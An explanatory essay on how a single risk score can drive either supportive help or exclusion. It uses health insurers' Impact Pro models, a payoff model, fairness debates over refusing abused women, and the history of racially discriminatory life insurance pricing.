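# When One Prediction Can Be Used to Help People or to Exclude Them

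## How one risk score supports two opposite decisions

A risk score is a statistical model's numerical estimate of how likely or how costly a future event is for a particular person. Health insurers estimate members' medical bills for the next year, schools estimate pupils' risk of dropping out, and some police departments have estimated residents' risk of being shot. Whoever holds the score decides separately how to use it. An insurer that expects a woman to need hospital care can have a nurse call her, or it can charge her more or turn her down.

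Supportive use of a risk score means offering the flagged person something they may accept or decline, while exclusionary use means refusing, removing, watching or punishing that person, or charging them more. The target is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as next year's cost. The threshold is the score at which its holder acts, and the holder can move it without changing the model.

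Both uses are easiest to see together in American health insurance, where vendors have sold them in one package. Impact Pro is software that scores an insurer's members from their claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send in. Its vendor, OptumInsight (earlier Ingenix), belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns a very large insurer. *Predictive Models* (Wickstrom, 2011), a presentation on the company's models given that November by an OptumInsight vice president, lists two business applications for Impact Pro on one slide. One is medical management, which covers finding the right patients and giving them the right help at the right time, and the other is underwriting, which covers setting the right premium rate and attracting and retaining "good business".

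### From seven markers to $28,292

Wickstrom worked through the example of one member, a man between 55 and 64 with diabetes and heart failure. Impact Pro uses twelve months of medical and pharmacy claims, the member's age and sex, and laboratory results where the insurer has them. It groups the claims into episodes of care, so that a hospital bill, a prescription and a follow-up visit for one illness count together. From the episodes it assigns markers, characteristics that help distinguish high-cost people from low-cost ones. The 2011 version had about 900 markers, and this man had seven of them. OptumInsight estimated a weight for each marker from the records of about 14 million people, and a member's score is the sum of the weights of their markers.

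| Marker | Weight | Predicted annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.4538 | $1,851 |
| Diabetes, added severity (level II) | 0.7361 | $3,003 |
| Hospital stay for diabetes in the last three months | 2.5547 | $10,423 |
| Heart failure | 0.8239 | $3,362 |
| Heart failure, added severity (level I) | 0.2214 | $903 |
| Frequent care for heart failure in the last three months | 1.4779 | $6,030 |
| Male, aged 55 to 64 | 0.6666 | $2,720 |
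| Total | 6.9344 | $28,292 |

A score of 1 represents an average person in the population used to build the model. Dividing the man's predicted cost by his score gives about $4,080 for that average person, so his predicted cost is nearly seven times the average.

Having the two diseases accounts for only 18% of the man's score. The two markers for events in the last three months, the hospital stay and the frequent heart-failure care, account for 58%. If the same hospital stay had happened four to twelve months ago, its weight would have been 1.1661, and his total would have dropped to about 5.5, or about $22,600.

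The $28,292 figure is a fair guess at the average cost for many men with these seven markers, but a poor guess for any particular man. Wickstrom reported that the model behind this example explained 26% of the variation in members' costs. *A Comparative Analysis of Claims-Based Tools for Health Risk Assessment* (Winkelman and Mehmud, 2007), a Society of Actuaries study of twelve such tools, had found 24.4% for an earlier version, the best result among the tools that did not use a member's past spending as an input. The study also found that, for the 1% of members who turned out to cost the most, even a recalibrated Impact Pro predicted only about 30% of their actual costs.

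### The care manager and the underwriter

Care management is extra help, such as a nurse's calls, for patients whom an insurer or clinic expects to need a lot of care. Wickstrom illustrated it with two men with diabetes. Patient A, aged 52, had cost $21,700 in the past year, and Patient B, aged 60, had cost $25,400, so a manager who went by past spending would call B first. Impact Pro ranked A first, giving him a risk score of 9.0 and a 29.2% chance of a hospital stay in the next three months, against 4.0 and 6.9% for B. Patient A had had a heart attack six months earlier, whereas many of B's visits were for carpal tunnel syndrome.

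The care manager sees a patient profile as well as the score. A's profile showed that he had stopped refilling his beta-blockers (heart drugs) and that nobody was managing his cardiac care. B's showed no eye exam, no recent blood-sugar test and no primary care doctor. The software put both men in the diabetes programme, A at level 4 (high) and B at level 2. Here a threshold determines how much help each man gets, and the nurse uses the alerts to decide what to talk about.

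An underwriter does not need the alerts. Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover an applicant or group, and at what price. It includes risk classification, which sorts people into groups by expected claims. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Classification in the Voluntary Individual Health Insurance Market* (2009) gave an example in which a heart condition raises an applicant's expected costs by 50% and healthy habits lower them by 10%. The insurer then rates the applicant at 140% of the standard risk and would typically offer a policy at a higher premium. A man at nearly seven times the average is far above 140%, and the Academy noted that insurers may treat people with extremely high expected costs as uninsurable.

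The actuaries had a serious reason for defending this. Adverse selection is the tendency of people who expect claims to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from others. If everyone pays the same price, the sick get a bargain while the healthy overpay. Some healthy people then leave, which raises the average claim and then the price. The Academy thought that this process often settles at a higher but stable premium, but that in extreme cases it never settles. A nurse's call needs no such defence, but it doesn't stop healthy customers from leaving.

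Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has barred American insurers from pricing individual and small-group policies by health. They can still price large employers' policies this way, and according to The Actuary's *The Old and the Beautiful*, they attribute each member's expected cost to the group. Suppose a firm covers 50 people, 49 of them average and the fiftieth the man in Wickstrom's example. The group's expected cost per head rises from $4,080 to about $4,564, or 12%. The effect on him is indirect. The insurer doesn't refuse to cover him, but the added cost gives his employer a reason to wish he worked elsewhere.

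Insurers do not always use everything they know. Fleitas, Gowrisankaran and Lo Sasso (2025) found that before the Affordable Care Act's pricing rules, one large insurer passed only 11% of changes in small groups' health risk through to their premiums, although it had a risk score and a legal right to price on it. At that rate, the $484 per head in the invented firm would add about $53 to the price. The pattern fits an insurer that has in effect promised not to raise its customers' premiums sharply when they fall ill. The restraint was partial, since the same economists found a stronger link between risk and premiums in equilibrium.

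### What the two uses share

The nurse and the underwriter see slightly different scores because Impact Pro has separate models for separate uses, each with its own weights for the markers. The models use the same claims, the same markers, and the same software to sort claims into episodes.

The two models also cover different periods. The care-management model is "12-0-12", meaning it uses twelve months of data to predict the next twelve, with no gap. The underwriting model is "12-6-12", with a six-month gap between the data and the predicted year. Winkelman and Mehmud explained that underwriters need the gap because insurers take several months on average to pay claims, so the latest data are always incomplete, and because there is often a further delay before the predicted period starts. An underwriter pricing a policy that starts in January might have to work with claims that end in June.

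The gap makes prediction harder. According to Wickstrom, the 2011 version explained 26.0% of the variation in costs for care management and 20.1% for underwriting. A hospital stay last month is a strong sign of costs next month but a weaker sign of costs that begin half a year later, so the underwriting model probably relies less on recent crises and more on lasting illness.

Having separate models does not keep the two uses apart. Optum released the engine inside Impact Pro as its own product, and a 2022 white paper, Optum's *Symmetry Risk Engine*, describes the cost models as suitable both for finding members at risk of high costs and for actuarial pricing. According to Optum, underwriters typically use models with a three-month or six-month gap, but the calculation also lets them use the score without a gap. Optum intended some of its other models for helping people. Its models of hospital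 admission are for care managers, and its model of avoidable emergency visits is for programmes that get people to a doctor sooner.

The white paper also gives a worked example, a woman of 62 with a score of 5.1579. The largest item, 1.3080, comes from her 15 recent bouts of contact with doctors about diabetes, at 0.0872 each. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use one system for both purposes, because a nurse who persuades her to see her doctor more often raises her score, at least for a while. If an underwriting model also gives such contact a positive weight, the nurse's help makes her look more expensive.

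### Selling both uses since 2011

Optum's product page for *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk* presents the software as a way to find people who will benefit from health programmes. But in a 2019 flyer, *Improve your financial outcomes*, Optum's actuarial consultants advertised new models that improve Impact Pro's risk scores for underwriting. They also offered to build members' risk profiles for renewal underwriting from data on income, health literacy, transportation and social isolation. A care manager who learns that a patient has no way to get to the clinic can arrange a ride, while an underwriter can only use that information to adjust a price. Optum nevertheless promised gains in "member outcomes" as well as in underwriting.

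A newer Optum product, *Group Risk Analytics*, is designed for pricing. It scores employers that are not yet an insurer's customers, using a list of the people to cover and de-identified medical and pharmacy data from third parties. The 2021 brochure says the product runs on the Symmetry Risk Engine and promises insurers competitive premiums on "the most attractive groups". *Group Risk Analytics* (2025) calls them "groups with favorable risk profiles". An insurer that pursues these groups is also choosing to pass over others, whose members will never know they were scored.

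Optum's current web page for *Group Risk Analytics* describes finding patterns in emergency department visits and feeding the results into "pricing models or care management workflows". In 2022, Optum had designed a model of emergency visits to help people. A prediction target that seems suited only to helping people can evidently be used in pricing too.

Other vendors have gone further in combining the two uses. Gradient AI's *Renewal analytics for existing business* (2026) lists underwriters and case managers among the users of a single tool. They can go from an insurer's whole portfolio down to one member's conditions and drug history, and a built-in calculator turns predicted risk into a renewal price.

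Advertising shows what a vendor thinks customers want, but it is weaker evidence of what customers do. State insurance regulators have asked insurers directly, and their national association, the NAIC, reported the answers, due in January 2025, in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Of 93 companies, 84% used AI or machine learning. Among those selling individual policies, 61% were using or exploring it for disease management. Thirty-eight companies were using, planning or exploring it for setting rates in that market, but none reported a rating factor in production. One insurer described models that predict attempted suicide, uncontrolled diabetes or loneliness, and said care managers then contact the members at high risk. One would expect this pattern where the law forbids pricing by health, although the survey does not separate the effect of the law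 from other reasons.

Both uses can be large and deliberate. Cigna (2026) announced that predictive analytics would help it bring clinical support to 20% more customers with complex or chronic needs, and expected to save $200 million in medical costs over three years. The actuarial consultancy Milliman has published a case study on which illnesses an insurer should screen for in applicants for Medicare supplement policies, which pay costs that the federal Medicare programme leaves to patients. Applicants with a screened condition do not get the policy. Milliman's model searched for the most profitable conditions to add to the screening list, up to three at a time. Adding the best three was projected to be more profitable than screening for every significant condition.

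### An early warning and a wider term

Doctors and health researchers noticed the problem at about the time of Wickstrom's talk. In *The Promise and Peril of Healthcare Forecasting*, Wharam and Weiner (2012) pointed out that forecasting, risk adjustment and actuarial science use similar statistics for different purposes. Forecasters want to intervene with a patient, actuaries want to set premiums and decide who is eligible, and risk adjustment pays insurers more for sicker members so that avoiding them is less profitable. They warned that some vendors openly acknowledged customers could use forecasting tools to avoid high-risk patients or find people who would stay healthy.

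Their support for this was thin: a journal article, a Deloitte presentation on property and casualty insurance, and a web page from the data company Verisk. These sources show that sellers talked about avoidance, but not how many insurers practised it. But the warning did not come from opponents of prediction, since Weiner had helped to develop a competing scoring system at Johns Hopkins University, which earns royalties from it.

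Wharam and Weiner also saw that a supportive programme can itself exclude people. Some health plans kept insuring patients with mental illness, addictions or language barriers but left them out of disease management, and so without a nurse's help, because those traits might predict that the help would do little.

People often call this kind of change function creep, the spread of a system from its approved use to others. Koops, in *The concept of function creep* (2021), defines it more narrowly as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data system properly does. Impact Pro does not fit either definition well, because OptumInsight was selling it for underwriting in 2011 and did not add that purpose later. A patient who knew the software only from a nurse's call might still see underwriting as function creep, which is a reason to ask what the owner told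 people as well as what it planned.

### Three possible controls

Three things might keep a score in supportive use. The first is what it predicts. A nurse can do more with a prediction of avoidable emergency visits than with a prediction of total cost, and auditors have found racial bias in a care-management score that predicted cost. The second is who can see it. Gradient AI's customers give underwriters and case managers the same tool, but an insurer could give it only to case managers. The third is a binding rule on the owner, such as the ban on pricing insurance by health. An owner who gains more from excluding people than from helping them will have reason to work around the first two.

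No single kind of evidence can test all of this. Theory can show when the holder of a score gains by helping people and when by excluding them, if its assumptions about costs and prices hold. Archives show what companies did over decades with few rules to stop them, but only for firms whose records survive. Natural experiments, in which a law bars some insurers but not others from using a prediction, come closest to isolating the effect of a rule. Field trials can establish whether the help does any good, because they assign it at random. An audit tests the choice of target by comparing the people a score selects with the people who need help. Case reports can prove that a system sold as help has harmed the people it flagged, but not how often that happens. Design documents and statutes record what an owner has promised or must do, but not whether the owner complies.

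## Theory: when the holder of a score gains by helping and when by excluding

The man with diabetes and heart failure in Wickstrom's example had expected claims of $28,292 a year. His insurer could send him a nurse or try to get rid of him, and a simple model shows when each choice is profitable. Every figure in this illustrative model except the $28,292 is invented.

### A payoff model

Let e be a person's expected yearly claims and P the yearly payment the insurer receives for covering them. Help costs c once and cuts claims by a fraction d. The person stays with the insurer for T years. Excluding the person costs the insurer k, which includes legal fees, fines and damage to its reputation. Compared with doing nothing:

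- helping gains d·e·T − c
- excluding gains (e − P)·T − k

If P = $6,000, d = 10%, c = $2,000 and T = 1, the nurse saves $2,829 in claims, so the insurer gains about $829 by helping the man. Excluding him saves $28,292 in claims but loses $6,000 in income, a gain of $22,292 − k. The insurer gains more by excluding him unless k is more than about $21,463.

If P equals e, as it would under full risk adjustment, excluding him gains nothing and any penalty makes it a loss, while helping him still gains $829. Even with no penalty, helping gains more than excluding once P passes about $27,463, or 97% of his expected cost.

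| Payment (P) | Years (T) | Gain from helping | Gain from excluding, before k | k needed to make helping pay better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 1 | $829 | $22,292 | $21,463 |
| $6,000 | 3 | $6,488 | $66,876 | $60,388 |
| $25,000 | 1 | $829 | $3,292 | $2,463 |
| $25,000 | 3 | $6,488 | $9,876 | $3,388 |
| $28,292 | 1 | $829 | $0 | none |
| $28,292 | 3 | $6,488 | $0 | none |

A longer stay gives the insurer more time to collect the savings from helping, but in the table it favours help only when the payment is nearly right. Each extra year adds $2,829 to the gain from helping, but at a payment of $6,000 it adds $22,292 to the gain from excluding. The model probably overstates the figures for later years, since much of this man's score came from recent crises that may not recur. Short stays discourage help, because the insurer doesn't recover the cost of the nurse if he leaves within about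 eight and a half months. *The Promise and Peril of Healthcare Forecasting* blamed rapid turnover, along with rules that then let insurers deny cover to some high-risk people, for health plans' habit of predicting next year's costs and readmissions. The same techniques could find people who need cancer screening or cholesterol control, but those savings may arrive when the person is with another insurer.

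The model also assumes that P stays the same after the nurse finishes her work. If whoever pays the insurer cuts P as soon as the man's claims fall, the savings go to the payer, and the insurer has less reason to hire the nurse. Real risk adjustment is less complete than the version in the table, and Wharam and Weiner warned that insurers and doctors could still profit under it by choosing healthier patients.

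A fine raises k only in proportion to the chance of paying it. If one exclusion in ten leads to a fine, the fine has to be about $214,600 to deter as much as a certain cost of $21,463. Some of k comes from costs that no regulator imposes. For example, the large insurer that passed on only 11% of changes in small groups' risk may have been protecting its customers' trust.

A more accurate model can make both helping and excluding more profitable, so accuracy alone does not determine which the insurer will choose. Suppose a crude model cannot tell this man from an average member who will cost $4,080, and predicts $16,186 for each. By that prediction, a nurse would save $1,619 per person, less than the $2,000 she costs, so the insurer would help neither. An accurate model makes the man worth helping, but it also increases the gain from excluding him. With the crude model, the insurer would have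 to drop both members to gain $20,372 before k, whereas the accurate model lets it gain $22,292 before k by dropping only the man, and keep the profitable member.

The insurer loses money on any member whose expected claims exceed $6,000, but at these figures the nurse saves enough to cover her cost within a year only if expected claims exceed $20,000. For members between those amounts, such as one expected to cost $12,000, the insurer gains by excluding them but not by having the nurse call.

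### The insurers' case

A government can make P match e by topping up the insurer's income, or the insurer can do so by charging the man himself $28,292. Either one removes the insurer's reason to refuse him, though charging him works only if he can pay. Insurers and economists call a price that equals a person's expected claims actuarially fair.

The economic case for such prices rests on adverse selection. Kenneth Arrow, in his 1963 article on the economics of medical care, thought equal premiums would not last in a truly competitive market, because rival plans would attract healthy people with lower prices.

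Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the problem more formally in 1976. In their model, buyers know their own risk and insurers do not. A single policy for everybody cannot last, because a rival can always offer a policy with slightly less cover at a lower price that attracts only low-risk buyers. If the market settles at all, high-risk buyers get full cover at a price that matches their own claims, while low-risk buyers get cheap cover that is too limited to attract high-risk buyers.

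This gives insurers a good argument for prediction. With an accurate score they could sell full cover to low-risk buyers too, and high-risk buyers would be no worse off, since they were already paying their full cost. The argument fails where a law or an employer has pooled the two groups, because high-risk members then pay less than they cost, and the score could end that subsidy.

How quickly an insurance pool breaks up depends on how much its healthy members value insurance. *Premium Justice* (Pantin, 2025) gives an example with two customers. Charles expects $5,000 of medical costs and would pay up to $6,250 for cover. David expects $3,500 and would pay up to $4,375. An insurer without overheads could charge both $4,250, the average of their expected costs, and both would buy. David would pay $750 more than his expected costs, but he dislikes risk enough to stay.

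If Wickstrom's man joins a pool of 27 people like David, the average cost is $4,385 and the others all have reason to leave. If he joins 28, it is $4,355 and they stay. So adverse selection can break up a small pool but leave a slightly larger one intact. Pantin points out that rough classes are often enough to keep low-risk buyers in, that inertia keeps many of them in anyway, and that economists have found death spirals surprisingly hard to observe. On this view, the theory supports some sorting of customers, but not ever finer sorting.

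The type of insurance also matters. The reinsurer Gen Re, which has a financial interest in the question, defends underwriting for individual life and disability policies because people choose whether to buy them and how much coverage to get. It accepts that equal treatment works when everyone participates, and that medical insurance comes closer to this.

Pantin nevertheless defends accurate pricing on grounds of equality. Each customer's benefit from insurance is the most they would have paid minus the price. At the single price of $4,250, Charles benefits by $2,000 and David by $125. If each pays his own expected cost, Charles benefits by $1,250 and David by $875. Pantin argues that the more equal split is fairer because the pool creates the benefit and needs both of them.

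The arithmetic is right, but the argument includes only the gains from the insurance contract. Charles still has a genetic disease, and now he also pays $1,500 a year more than David. The argument also assumes that a person's willingness to pay rises with expected cost. Under the example's 25% rule, Wickstrom's man would be willing to pay up to $35,365 for insurance, but many people do not have that much. If a person cannot afford the fair price, there is no gain to divide. *Premium Justice* concedes that the case against risk-based pricing is strong where regulating private insurance is the only politically workable way to guarantee basic care.

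### The women insurers refused

In the 1990s American insurers had to publicly defend accurate underwriting of women whose husbands or partners had beaten them. In October 1993 State Farm refused a Pennsylvania woman life, health and mortgage disability insurance, and another company refused her life insurance, because her medical records showed a single incident of abuse. *Insurance Discrimination Against Victims of Domestic Violence* (Fromson and Durborow, 2016) describes her case and dozens of others. Fromson and Durborow are advocates, and Fromson's organisation took up this woman's case, but they also report what insurers told officials. In 1994 the staff of a House of Representatives subcommittee informally surveyed the sixteen largest insurers, and eight said they considered domestic violence when deciding whether to issue a policy and what to charge. In formal state surveys the following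 year, 26% of 489 companies in Pennsylvania and 24% of 114 in Kansas said they used it.

The Pennsylvania survey also gave much higher figures for new applications, including 74% of life insurers and 65% of health insurers. These cannot describe the same set of companies as the 26% figure and probably cover only those that had already said yes, so the 26% is safer to use.

The insurers usually learned of the abuse from medical records, which applicants had often signed a release to share. Doctors had been recording abuse more often because new protocols encouraged them to identify abused patients and refer them for help. Once the refusals became known, some doctors worried that documenting abuse would harm their patients, and advocates feared that women would stop telling their doctors. The payoff model leaves this effect out. Excluding people based on a record made to help them gives doctors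 a reason to stop recording abuse and patients a reason to stop disclosing it, and doctors can't refer a woman for help if they don't know she is being abused.

Companies gave two sorts of reason for refusing to insure battered women. A spokesperson for one compared a woman who stayed with a violent man to a diabetic who won't take insulin. Another company said that insuring such women "might provide an incentive to murder". The Associated Press' *Activists Say Insurers Deny Coverage to Battered Women* (1994) reported that some insurers presented refusal as partly a protection for the women, whose attackers might be the beneficiaries. The comparison with insulin assumes that leaving makes a woman safer, but women who leave are at especially high risk of being killed. The worry about murder has some force for a life policy that pays the husband, but it does not explain why companies refused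 health insurance.

The insurers were right, however, that abused women faced a higher risk of injury and death, and a price that ignored this would have been less accurate. The law professor Deborah Hellman used the refusals as her case study in *Is Actuarially Fair Insurance Pricing Actually Fair?* (1997) and restated her argument in general form in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020). She grants that the insurer did not cause the abuse and may be predicting correctly, but she objects that charging a woman more because she was abused compounds the injustice. She defines compounding an injustice as taking a past injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for an action that makes the harm worse.

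Hellman thinks the prospect of compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, but that other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a person may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's violence stems from abuse in childhood. For life insurance, though, she thinks the reason is strong enough to prevail, because an insurer could spread the cost by charging everybody a little more.

As Arrow had seen, an insurer that does this alone will lose customers to competitors that don't, so Hellman concludes that a law binding all insurers may be needed. By 2016 forty-five states had some such law, but the protection was very uneven. These laws raise k only if people find out why they were refused, and Fromson and Durborow note that insurers generally did not have to tell them. In 2006 Blue Cross Blue Shield of New Mexico refused a woman because her former husband had assaulted her four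 years earlier, although state law forbade this. She got her policy after an appeal to the state's insurance authorities.

It is less clear how the argument applies to the man with diabetes and heart failure. Hellman distinguishes injustice, a harm that results from a wrong, from misfortune, a harm that does not. She suspects that compounding misfortune may also be objectionable, but she defends only the claim about injustice. That claim covers the man if he is ill partly because discrimination kept him poor, but not if bad luck made him ill, and an insurer can rarely know which is true. Hellman recommends acting on the best available evidence and giving less weight to the reason against compounding injustice when that evidence is weak.

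Her critics dispute different parts of this. In *Abusing Discrimination*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, attacks model legislation to protect abuse victims. It argues that abuse is nothing like race or sex, and that a law against using it forces low-risk customers to subsidise high-risk ones. The law does have that effect, but this is an objection only if the low-risk customers were entitled to the lower price. *Reasonable restrictions on underwriting* rejects the main arguments that actuarially fair premiums are unjust, but also finds that the usual defences of underwriting go too far, since they would give insurers more freedom than most other businesses have.

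Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson share some of Hellman's concerns. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen finds problems that call for amending the duty as Hellman states it. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, instead finds accurate predictions troubling because they reproduce a society's inequalities between groups such as races and sexes, which then lead to stereotypes and further disadvantage. He cares much more about the future effects on society than about the history of a particular person's disadvantage.

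The two views can lead to different recommendations. Eidelson describes a bank whose strict lending rules turn away most Black applicants. If looser rules would lead many of the new borrowers into foreclosure, he would keep the strict ones. Hellman would still count the refusals as a wrong that has to be outweighed. Her account seems to fit the case of abused women better, because it explains what each refused woman can complain of, even if the insurers refusing them were too few to change the position of women in general.

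On both accounts, a more accurate score would not remove the objection, because an insurer that correctly identified every abused woman would still charge all of them more.

### Who bears the errors

Real scores are also sometimes wrong, and the harm this does depends on how they are used. Suppose a model scores 1,000 people, 100 of whom will run into trouble. It flags 100 people and is right about 40 of them, so it flags 60 people by mistake and misses 60 who will run into trouble.

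If the owner excludes everyone flagged, this harms the 60 people flagged by mistake and also the 40 flagged correctly, who lose something while in real need. If the owner offers help instead, the 60 flagged by mistake can decline it, and the serious failure is that nobody calls the 60 people in need who were not flagged. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe an error of this kind in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). In an outside test, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of the patients who had it, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

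The owner has more reason to correct some of these mistakes than others. In the payoff model, it pays $2,000 each time it helps someone who did not need it. When it wrongly excludes an average member, it loses only $1,920 of yearly profit, while the member may lose their insurance. It cannot easily see any cost from the people a helping programme misses.

Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing models that Pedro Saleiro and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2018, includes a "fairness tree" that branches on whether the action following a flag is punitive or assistive. If the action is punitive, the auditor checks whether some groups suffer more false alarms than others. If it is assistive, the auditor checks whether the model misses more of the people in need in some groups than in others.

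The choice of branch can reverse the verdict. Suppose the 1,000 people live in two neighbourhoods:

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 500 | 500 |
| In trouble | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged | 70 | 30 |
| Flagged and in trouble | 30 | 10 |
| Flagged by mistake, among those not in trouble | 40 of 450 (9%) | 20 of 450 (4%) |
| Missed, among those in trouble | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

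Using the score to exclude people is unfair to A, because residents of A who are in no trouble are twice as likely to be excluded as those in B. If the owner uses it to help people instead, it is unfair to B, because the model misses four-fifths of B's residents in need. An auditor's approval for one use does not cover the other, so the auditor should check the score again if the owner changes how it uses the flags.

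### High risk is not high benefit

So far the payoff model has used the same d, the fraction by which help cuts claims, for everyone, but in practice d varies a great deal. If a nurse's help costs $2,000 and cuts a $28,292 bill by 2%, it saves $566 and the insurer loses $1,434. If the same help cuts a $12,000 bill by 30%, it saves $3,600 and the insurer gains $1,600. A care manager who works down a list from the highest score will call the person with the larger bill first, even though the insurer gains only by helping the other.

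In a 2010 article in the Milbank Quarterly, Geraint Lewis used the term "impactibility" for how likely a patient is to respond to preventive help. He drew on interviews with thirty American organisations that build, assess or use predictive models. Some organisations gave priority to patients whose diseases respond well to preventive care, and some tried to match each patient with the kind of help most likely to work. Others left out the patients they thought least likely to respond. Wharam and Weiner add that even a perfect list of high-risk patients may be of little use where medicine has little to offer them.

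Choosing people by expected benefit is sensible when nurses are scarce, but it also gives a respectable reason for leaving people out, as in the plans that kept patients with addictions, mental illness or language barriers off their programmes. A low d may be due more to the programme than to the patient. If a nurse who speaks only English cuts a Spanish speaker's claims by 2%, adding a $500 interpreter might raise that to 10%. On a $28,292 bill, helping would then gain $329 instead of losing $1,434.

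Estimates of d can also be self-confirming. Measuring how much help does for a group requires helping some of its members and comparing them with similar people who got none, preferably choosing at random who gets help. A plan that never enrols patients with addictions will therefore not collect evidence that its estimate for them was wrong.

And d measures the insurer's savings, which may have little to do with the patient's health. If a good nurse got Wickstrom's Patient B the doctor and the tests he lacked, his claims would go up, at least at first. A model trained to find savings would give him a low or even negative d, and an insurer that followed it would not call him.

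## Historical records: life insurers that refused people and nursed them, 1860 to 1950

A life insurer pays when its customer dies, so it saves money when the customer lives longer. American life companies therefore had a reason to help their customers from the start, and they also knew more than most doctors about who died early. From the 1860s they used that knowledge to refuse people or charge them more. In 1909 the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company also began sending nurses to sick customers.

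### How extra deaths became a price

Life companies began requiring medical examinations in the 1860s, according to the National Library of Medicine's online history *Collecting and Applying Data to Reduce Risks*. After 1885 their doctors tested applicants' urine for sugar, a sign of diabetes, and for albumin, a protein that can indicate kidney disease. The tests were cheap and could detect disease in people who felt well.

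Life insurers grouped everyone who had the same test result and counted how many more of them died than expected, whereas a private doctor wants to know what is wrong with a patient and what might help. The historian Daniel Bouk, in *The Science of Difference* (2011), credits insurers with inventing the medical "impairment", which in practice meant a trait with a known effect on a group's death rate.

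Most companies had too few cases of any one impairment for reliable statistics, so they pooled their records. The Actuarial Society of America's 1903 study covered 98 classes of risk, including build, occupation, medical history and place of residence. Its title gives the number of companies as 34, but the National Library of Medicine counts 38. Later joint studies found higher death rates among people more than 25% overweight for their height. Slightly underweight people lived longer than average, which surprised doctors who associated thinness with tuberculosis.

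Insurers also collected blood pressure readings, and by 1925 they could define hypertension as a systolic pressure of 140 to 160 or more. Their data included applicants they had rejected, so they could check whether the refusals had been justified.

A life insurer could use a count of extra deaths to set a higher price or to refuse people. In an invented example, 10 in every 1,000 men aged 40 die in a year, but 15 in every 1,000 of those with a certain urine result do. If each man has a $1,000 policy, the five extra deaths cost $5,000, and the company can cover them by charging each man in the group about $5 a year more. If 40 in every 1,000 men in that group die, the extra charge is $30. The company could offer the policy at that price, or it could decide that anyone willing to pay so much probably knows he is dying, and refuse the whole group.

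Many applicants had several impairments at once. At New York Life, the medical director Oscar Rogers and the actuary Arthur Hunter handled this with a points system. An average applicant scored 100, and the company added points for each unfavourable trait and subtracted points for each favourable one. The American Academy of Actuaries' 140% rating, from a century later, uses the same arithmetic.

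Classification also helped some people get insurance. Companies that had refused everyone with a particular impairment could use the 1903 results to accept some of them at a higher premium.

### A third less for the same premium

Working-class families bought a different product, industrial insurance. The policies were small, worth about $100 on average, and meant to pay for a funeral. The agents who sold them visited every week to collect premiums of five or ten cents. Prudential started selling them in 1875, and Metropolitan and John Hancock followed in 1879. To save the doctor's fee, the companies at first did not require a medical examination, and later required one only sometimes. Wolff (2011) notes in *The Money Value of Risk* that studies found the benefit of examining applicants disappeared within two years of the sale.

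At first black and white customers got the same benefits for the same premiums. In March 1881 Prudential told its agents that black adults would get a third less in benefits, and that the premium for black children would rise to five cents a week. Metropolitan, which had stopped insuring black people, resumed later that year but gave them two-thirds of the benefits it gave white customers. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) traces these practices through company histories and later lawsuits.

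The companies justified the cuts by pointing to a real gap in mortality. In the early 1890s, the death rate of black people in southern cities was about 1.6 times that of white people. But the companies ignored other mortality gaps. In 1884 Prudential dropped its restrictions on every dangerous occupation except military service, and by 1898 it was insuring nearly 18,000 miners. The industrial companies also charged men and women the same. In Metropolitan's figures for 1911 to 1916, the death rate of white men aged 35 to 44 was 72% above that of white women, while the rate for black men of that age was 20% above that of white men. Among younger adults, the racial gap was larger than the gap between men and women. Heen concludes that the companies treated white men as the norm for pricing.

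In 1884, Massachusetts banned unequal premiums and benefits. The law also required a company that refused a black applicant to provide, on request, a doctor's certificate that the reason was the applicant's health and not their colour. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and Minnesota had passed similar laws by 1895. Rhode Island passed one too, but repealed it before 1906.

The companies protested, and when that failed they changed how they sold. Metropolitan told its agents not to solicit black customers in those states, and Prudential stopped soliciting them anywhere. John Hancock did not solicit them either, and it paid agents no commission on policies they sold to black customers. This continued until about 1953, according to an expert witness who reviewed its records for the company in a later lawsuit. The witness estimated that John Hancock sold 70 million industrial policies, 550,000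 of them to black customers, and that it sold about 400,000 of those 550,000 in 1954 or later.

The laws controlled the price a company could quote to a black applicant, but they could not make agents visit black families. Agents sold nearly all of this insurance, so the doctor's certificate was no use to people whom nobody had invited to apply.

Metropolitan returned to equal rates in 1894, but required every black applicant to have a full medical examination. In 1907 it introduced separate plans for "substandard" risks and paid agents no commission for selling standard policies to black customers. Bouk argues in *The Requirements of Risk* that insurers still believed differences in risk required discrimination after the laws passed, and that this belief eventually undermined the laws.

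### Hoffman's statistics

Prudential also wanted a scientific defence. In 1895 it hired Frederick Hoffman, a young German-born statistician who had already published an article predicting that black Americans would die out. His book *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* appeared the next year. Prudential had introduced the unequal benefits fifteen years earlier, so the research cannot have been the reason for them.

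Hoffman compiled 330 pages of death and disease statistics comparing black and white people. He found that black death rates were nearly twice as high in most age groups, and concluded that the cause was inherited inferiority. While working on the book, he wrote to his wife that "as little as possible shall I advance views of my own". In the same letter he said he would arrange the evidence to show the "moral justification" for white supremacy in the South without stating it.

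His main error was to compare the two races without separating people by income or living conditions, so his figures could not distinguish the effects of race from those of poverty. The black scholars Kelly Miller and W.E.B. Du Bois pointed this out at the time. In 1906 Du Bois used data from 34 leading life insurers to show that black people did better than the Irish and nearly as well as the Germans, both of whom the companies insured at ordinary rates. Judging by the number of companies, he was probably using the insurers' own study of 1903.

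An insurer can set a price knowing only how many people will die, but deciding whether help is worthwhile requires knowing why they die. Hoffman went beyond pricing when he argued that charity and public programmes could not improve black people's condition. In the terms of the payoff model, he set d, the fraction by which help cuts claims, at zero for a whole race, without having tested any help.

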